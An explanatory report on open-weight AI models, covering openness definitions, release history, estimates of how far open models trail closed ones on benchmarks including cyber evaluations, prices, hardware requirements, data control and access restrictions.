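# Sustaining open-weight AI development, and how it compares with closed development

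## What open-weight development is and what it depends on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anthropic's Claude is closed. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Llama, from the American company Meta, are open-weight.

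Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost everyone who uses one relies on a model that somebody else trained. How the developer releases the model determines what users can do with it.

### Weights, training and use

Language models are neural networks: layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a weight. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights of their connections, adds up the results and sends a new number on to the next layer. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, or trillions. (People also call them parameters, usually when counting them.)

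Training is the search for good values for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of data. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in that data. A token is a word or piece of a word, and also the unit in which companies count and price a model's use. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as correct mathematics. Last, they combine the model with other software, which often includes filters that block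 harmful requests and answers. Those filters are not part of the weights, so a downloaded model comes without them.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it, but still a lot. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many customers leave inference to a host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. The customer's software sends requests to the host's model through an interface called an API.

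Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour or add skills, such as legal drafting or a minority language. The resulting model is called a derivative of the original. Developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by late 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

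Distillation requires only another model's outputs, not its weights. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other models on the written-out reasoning of its own model R1. A developer can also distil from a closed model through its API, even if the owner objects.

### From fully closed to fully open

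Models range from those outsiders cannot access to those they could rebuild, with several levels of openness in between. The levels below follow Bengio and colleagues.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
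| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | The same, for any purpose | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

People commonly call all of the last three levels "open source". Most models described this way are only open-weight, partly because of what their developers publish and partly because of their licences.

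The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, defines open-source AI in its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. People must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data it has no right to share, but it must describe that data fully, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it.

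Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the definition requires.

Licences are the other obstacle. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, sorts them into permissive and custom. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires companies selling inference to have a separate agreement with Moonshot above a $20 million revenue threshold. Llama's licence includes an acceptable-use policy and a branding rule. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

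The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework keeps the two problems apart. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, use "completeness" for how much of the work a developer publishes and "openness" for whether the licences allow free use. They list 17 components of a release and arrange them in three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
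- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and snapshots of the weights from partway through training.

A release cannot qualify for a class if any component the class requires has a restrictive licence. Llama reaches no class, and neither does BLOOM, a large model that a community project built in the open and published in 2022, because its licence restricts use. A well-documented model under a permissive licence can reach Class III and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test if its developer withholds the training code and the data recipe.

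The vocabulary is still inconsistent. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, calls a model "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence, whether or not its training data is public. The term more commonly, and more usefully, means a model published with its weights, training data and training code, such as Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2.

The missing material matters little to many users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reasonably argues that people who want to run or adapt a model would gain little from knowing how its developer derived the weights. It matters more to researchers, because without the training data nobody outside the company can check what the model learned from, or whether it scored well on a test because it had been trained on the questions.

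### Why publication is final

Developers cannot take back weights they have released. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a file, which stops some casual users, but copies people have already downloaded remain. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Contract terms help less than they seem to. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allow it to restrict use remotely, as Lambert notes, but Google cannot technically control a copy on a disconnected machine.

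Going from closed to open, on the other hand, is possible at any time. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23, 2026 and, in its announcement on the Kimi website, promised the weights by November 4. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on launch day, when it was in every practical sense still closed. The weights came out on the promised date. A developer that waits keeps both options, and a developer that publishes has used one of them up. (Thieves could also take the choice away from a closed developer, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.)

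The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do its worrying in advance, and three terms come up whenever people discuss how:

- Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is a sensible yardstick with a known weakness, since a run of releases that each add a little can add up to a lot.
- Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive attempts to change its weights.
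- Staged release means opening access step by step, for example to vetted testers, then through an API, and only then by publishing the weights.

The same finality protects users. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep running the model even if the developer withdraws it, while a company that builds a product on a closed model can lose access when the owner withdraws it.

### Three meanings of "decentralised"

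Supporters often describe open-weight AI as decentralised. The word covers three things that need not go together.

Open-weight development can involve many independent organisations, but while many people adapt models, very few train large ones from scratch. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of the downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's summer report. Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

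It can also mean that many independent users control their own copies. In one of Mozilla's examples, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Users would keep this control even if a single company published all the weights, because their copies would keep working whatever the company did next. Model size is a bigger threat, because someone who uses a large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro through a host has no copy to control. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

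Decentralised training means training one model on computers in different places, often with different owners, connected by ordinary internet links. It is separate from openness, because a company can publish weights that it trained in a single building and a network of volunteers could keep its weights secret.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers were publishing weights before the present boom, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July, and the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B in September. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters in its largest version, came out in July 2024.

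Then the centre of activity moved to China. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

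GLM-5 came out in February 2026, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on December 1 (Amazon, 2026). On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models and Ergo led the American ones on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it, has averaged about four months since January 2026.

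| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M3 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling 2 Small |
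| Arcee AI | United States | Trinity Large |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |

Chinese companies dominate open-weight development by most counts. Their models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). That month, seven of the top ten models by tokens handled on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models, were Chinese and open-weight. When RedMonk surveyed models in May, all 17 Chinese models were open in some form, while 64% of the 42 American ones were closed.

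### What the next release depends on

Open-weight models that developers have already published will stay in circulation. If open-weight development fails, developers will stop releasing new ones, and people will keep running the models they have as those fall further behind closed models.

Open-weight development depends on money, because a developer has to pay for its next training run after giving away its last model. The developer also needs chips and data, and the data may include the outputs of stronger models. Its safety work has to be adequate for a model that nobody can recall once it is released. Publication has to be lawful, and because so many of the leading weights come from China, Beijing's rules matter as much as those of Washington or Brussels. Open-weight development also needs a community to maintain the shared tools, such as vLLM and SGLang, that people use to run the models.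 A shortfall in any one of these could be enough to prevent an open release. For example, a developer that runs short of money may keep its next model closed, and a government can block a release even if the developer is well funded.

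## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

If one of these conditions failed, the failure would eventually show in the capability lag. Even while they hold, the lag is one drawback for a company considering an open model, and for a government it is roughly the time left before anyone can download capabilities that only closed models have today. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, partly because open models are further behind on some tasks than on others, and partly because people measure the lag in different ways.

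### A worked example

An open model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the same test. Raschka measures the lag with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 2026, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

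The 64 days are Kimi's lag at release, which never changes. The 93 days are the time that had passed, as of December 3, since closed models first reached the level of the best open model. The two dates are 29 days apart, which accounts for the difference. The second figure grows by one every day until someone publishes a better open model, so over a year it would rise slowly and drop suddenly at each strong release. Commentators can therefore make open models look closer by quoting the lag at release, or further behind by quoting the second figure a few months after a release.

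The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. It was 52 days to the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale through Moonshot's API, and 64 days to the release of its weights.

By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These figures show no clear trend, especially since Ergo led only the American open models. They are also all backward-looking. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody can measure how long open developers will take to reach that score until one of them does.

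### Larger samples and harder tests

Epoch AI reached its four-month figure by averaging daily estimates from January 1 to May 28, 2026, because a single pair of models is a small sample. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

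That rule is lenient toward open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of reruns on resampled data. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows by two months, to six. The choice of rule makes such a large difference because the margins of error are wide. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

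In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by three months. The later estimate of four months is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it covers five months, while the earlier one is an average over almost three years.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that need ten years' experience in security. On these, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks that they had to attack on their own. On the main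 one, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, placing it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fitted this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which let it rank models that had not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

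On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own list of benchmarks in advance, so it cannot have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. DeepSeek itself conceded a longer lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

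### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI's list included tests whose questions are not public, which seems to be a large part of the explanation. In spring 2026, open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Those figures come from about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first passing a given score, say 40%, and an open model passing it.

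Public questions can leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying its questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed developers do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best. Lambert also thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this, and the private results support this view, since a model eight months behind the frontier is still very good.

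Private tests can overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results, and it still found a gap of eight months.

Difficulty matters too, and people easily confuse it with secrecy. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

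| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics | Public | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench, attacking a browser engine | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

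All the models score close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it cannot separate them, and including it in an average makes them look closer than they are. ExploitBench is public but still shows a wide gap because it is hard. PortBench is both private and hard, so its gap alone cannot prove that leakage is the cause.

The choice of tasks can double the measured lag behind the same closed model. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used benchmarks selected for the reasoning models of the time. R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on these, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

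A model can also be much weaker in one area than its average suggests. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

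Long tasks seem to be a general weakness of open models. A model working for hours has to keep track of its plan and recover from its own mistakes, and Lambert notes that users of open models have to clear the model's working context and start over more often. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it struggled with long tasks or because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they kept using Fable for their daily work. They attributed this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

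Measurements of a single skill mostly fall in the middle of the range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research rates models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they can do. It estimated a gap of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

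Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on demanding work in 2026. The shorter estimates mostly describe the gap on well-known public tests, or on the day a strong open model is released.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

These estimates all measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, for reasons of safety, business or secrecy, so the full gap between open and closed models is larger than these estimates.

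It is hard to say how much further. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days to release Claude Fable 5, assuming that training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release, which is about 289 days, or more than nine months, after the estimated end of training. The longer figure slightly overstates the gap, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, and a fair comparison would measure from the same stage for both models.

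Unreleased models also make the trend harder to interpret. If closed laboratories held back new models for longer, the public frontier would advance more slowly and the measured lag would shrink, even if open developers had not sped up. This would matter little to someone buying a model, but it would mislead a government that takes a short lag as a sign that the leading laboratories have lost their advantage.

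### Whether the lag will grow

The simplest reason to expect a wider gap is money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less computing power can't run as many experiments or train on as large a scale. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026. The effect on their models would follow three to nine months later, so good scores today don't show that a developer is well funded.

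Closed developers also see how their customers use the models. Much of recent training lets a model attempt realistic tasks and rewards success. The best source of those tasks is a product that people use all day at work, like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Interconnects, this is the first technical area that closed developers can clearly dominate. The advantage could matter most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, which have no equivalent of the huge public stock of program code. Distillation gives open developers some of what closed developers know, but according to Interconnects it probably doesn't determine whether open models keep up.

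So far, though, the closed laboratories' spending has not lengthened their lead. Lambert expects them to pull ahead and finds it surprising that they had not done so by mid-2026. Part of the reason may be that following costs less. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new practice tasks, and trailing companies later buy the same tasks at a steep discount. Those companies also already know which ideas worked.

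Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that in each era of AI, open models catch up in half the time they took in the one before. In the era of reasoning models, they took 8.5 months to match the first closed leader. In the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. I would not rely on this pattern, because it is based on three points and the researchers chose the eras and benchmarks themselves.

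In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated a shrinking gap and wrongly expected an open model to reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was still 93 days behind.

The same lag in months can also represent different amounts of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's index supports this. The best closed score rose by about nine points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April 2026 and scored 159. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a rise of 15 points in less than seven months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A four-month lag therefore now represents about twice as much progress as it did a year ago.

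Open models will most likely stay within several months of closed ones on programming and other work that a computer can check, and fall further behind on professional work where the useful data is private. There is very little evidence so far about that professional work, because hardly any good tests of it exist.

### What falling behind for good would look like

Open development is falling behind for good only if the lag keeps growing. If open models improve as fast as closed ones, the lag stays constant, whether it is four months or twelve. If they improve at half the speed, it grows by six months every year, and if developers stop releasing open models altogether, it grows by a full year every year. Because of the saw-tooth pattern, it takes at least a year of releases to tell whether the lag is growing.

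The most useful measure of the gap is how long open models take to match a fixed closed result on long, private tasks. Public indexes would probably be the last to show a widening gap, since open developers are best at keeping up on familiar benchmarks. AISI's 32-step network provides a starting point. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps on it in July 2026, and the longest lag AISI has reported is ten months. If no open model reaches that average by May 2027, the lag on this task will have passed AISI's previous maximum. One such miss could be bad luck, but luck would be unlikely to explain it if the lag grew again for each of the next two closed results.

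## Comparing who can use open and closed models, and on what terms

Customers who accept an open model several months behind the best models usually expect a lower price in return, and sometimes control over the model and the data that goes into it. The price advantage has shrunk since the summer of 2026. Only people who run the model on their own machines have full control, and very few people can do that with the largest open models.

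### Prices

Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, close to several closed models:

| Model | Type | Score | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
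|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 55 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | $10 | $50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, to November 30 | Closed | 53 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 | Closed | 53 | $4 | $20 |

The saving depends heavily on which closed model the buyer would otherwise choose. Kimi costs a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 or Astra, but half as much as Opus 5.5, which scores higher. Kimi was no cheaper than Gemini 4 Argon until the end of November. Closed developers are also cutting prices. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

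Prices per token can mislead, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another to finish the same task. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes the cost of running its whole benchmark on each model. In October, that cost was $3,658 for Kimi K3, $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 for Fable 5.1. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 cost $2,503, slightly more than Gemini 4 Argon at its launch price.

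The gap was much wider in July, when the CUNY AI Lab at the City University of New York compared prices. Leading closed models cost $12 to $30 per million output tokens, and the open models the lab used cost $0.87 to $4.40. The university has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses, and the lab has a fixed budget, so the lab runs nearly all its applications on open models. If every student used 100,000 output tokens a month, the monthly bill at July's prices would be $99,000 with GLM-5.2 and $675,000 with GPT-5.5. The lab points out that GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on one public programming test, although GPT-5.5 did much better on CAISI's private tests.

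CUNY buys access to the models through Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter instead of running them itself, and it can change supplier without changing model. Open models are cheap in large part because several hosts can sell the same one, and a host that did not train it has no training costs to recover.

Since July, the price gap between open and closed models has narrowed as open-model prices rose and closed-model prices fell. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price, so CUNY's lowest figure is probably out of date. Kimi K2.6 cost $3.49 per million output tokens in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10. The small closed models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each cost $0.50, less than any open model in CUNY's comparison.

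Many companies now send easy work to cheap models and save expensive ones for hard problems. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open models' share of the tokens passing through a popular gateway run by Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Cheap closed models compete directly for the easy work. If open models' share falls back as the prices of these closed models drop, it will suggest that most customers chose open models for their price and cared little about openness.

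### Who can run a model alone

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The files Moonshot published are 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. They are larger because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

All of this normally has to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, with room left for the text the model is working on. Nvidia's older H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 20 H100s. Eight of the newer B200s, the usual number in one server, fall about 25 gigabytes short. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with about 743 gigabytes to spare.

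Spheron rented out such a server for $53.92 an hour in November 2026, or about $472,000 for a year of continuous use. That was a "spot" price, meaning the owner can take the machine back at short notice, so a dependable service would cost more.

One server is also the minimum. The cloud company DigitalOcean notes that vLLM's developers recommend several for a service with real traffic, and Northflank, another cloud company, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. At Spheron's rate, 64 B300s would cost about $3.8 million a year.

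For most organisations, buying tokens is cheaper than renting a server. At K3.1 Pro's price, the server's hourly rent of $53.92 would buy about 5.4 million output tokens. Counting output alone, a customer who rented the server would have to generate 1,500 tokens a second, day and night, to get the same value. Large hosts can also reduce their costs by using racks of 72 linked chips. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, such a rack costs 22% to 38% less per token than B300 servers at the three response speeds compared.

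Smaller models are far easier to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which fill about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a good gaming computer can hold them. Between the two extremes, Kimi K2.6 needs eight H100s, according to the website Local AI Master.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | Under 1 billion | Under 0.5 GB | A phone | None |
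| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | One good graphics card, or one H100 | None, or about $19,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight H100s | About $154,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1,561 GB in practice) | Eight B300s | About $472,000 |

(The rents use Spheron's spot prices, which work out at $2.20 an hour for each H100.)

Almost anyone can run an open model with up to about 30 billion parameters. Running a trillion-parameter model takes a company or university department with a six-figure budget and staff who know how to run servers. Any well-funded organisation can run Kimi K3 itself, and everyone else can choose between the hosts that offer it.

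Users who run a smaller model give up some ability. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one that fitted on a single accelerator scored 23 points below it.

Hardware is only part of the difficulty of using open models. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the 1,411 respondents who named their obstacles, 27% chose the cost of computing, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment, and only 17% poor model performance.

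If the best open models keep growing faster than server memory, fewer organisations will be able to run each new one, even if its licence is completely free. Moonshot's model nearly tripled in size from K2.6 to K3, and another increase like that would require at least two B300 servers for the weights alone.

### Control of data and freedom to adapt

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to anyone. If it uses a host, the records go to the host whether the model is open or closed, but an open model gives the hospital a wider choice of hosts, including ones in its own country. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports, for example, that European Union agencies have been testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure.

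Closed developers offer contracts and certificates covering security and privacy. Mozilla concedes that closed services come with standard packages for security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and the deletion of customers' data, which anyone running an open model has to arrange separately. Anthropic will process requests only in the United States for 1.1 times the normal price. For a small organisation with no security staff, a good contract may well protect data better than running its own badly maintained server.

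Open models have a clearer advantage when it comes to adaptation. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers can fine-tune it, with what data and at what price, and can end the arrangement. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that a developer who has the weights can specialise a model without negotiating with a foreign provider. But fine-tuning usually takes more memory than running a model, so this freedom, too, is mostly limited to small and medium-sized models.

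### What researchers can do with weights

Someone using an API sees a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher with the weights can also record the numbers that each layer passes to the next, change some of them as the model runs, and see how the answer changes. This shows whether a pattern inside the model causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. The researcher can also retrain the model to test its safeguards, and give another team exactly the same model to repeat the experiment. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers only because it had the weights.

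Anyone with API access can investigate many questions about a model's behaviour. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected over 4,400 answers from models offered by European companies on subjects sensitive for Beijing. Asked in Chinese, Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang, or simply answered "no", 69 times out of 70. It never did so in French or English. To find out why the model gives such answers, a researcher would want the weights and probably the training data as well.

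Closed developers mostly offer researchers the same API that customers use, sometimes with fine-tuning, and give deeper or earlier access to partners they choose. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) argues that the public therefore has to trust their safety claims without being able to check them. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The argument slightly overstates the problem, since the British and American government institutes have tested leading closed models, but outside scientists who aren't invited can't check those results in the same depth.

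CFG suggests two compromises: letting credentialed researchers download powerful models, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, and building secure sandboxes where they can experiment without seeing the raw weights. A sandbox that let researchers read and alter a model's internal calculations would provide most of the scientific benefit. But the developer would still decide who got access and for how long, and a researcher with critical findings might reasonably worry about not getting access again.

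### How users can lose access

A price rise is the mildest form of loss, and the planned doubling of Gemini 4 Argon's price shows how quickly one can come. A developer can also withdraw a model, or a government can make it do so. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days from June 12, 2026, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese account of an essay by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The Trump administration had blocked both models, citing national security, and restored access after negotiating with Anthropic. Mensch, whose company sells a European alternative, stresses that banks, hospitals and government departments in Europe lost their best tools because of another country's decision.

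Some closed models never reach ordinary customers. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is especially good at finding security flaws, to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One anonymous source said that future programmes like these would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the government overruled such a decision.

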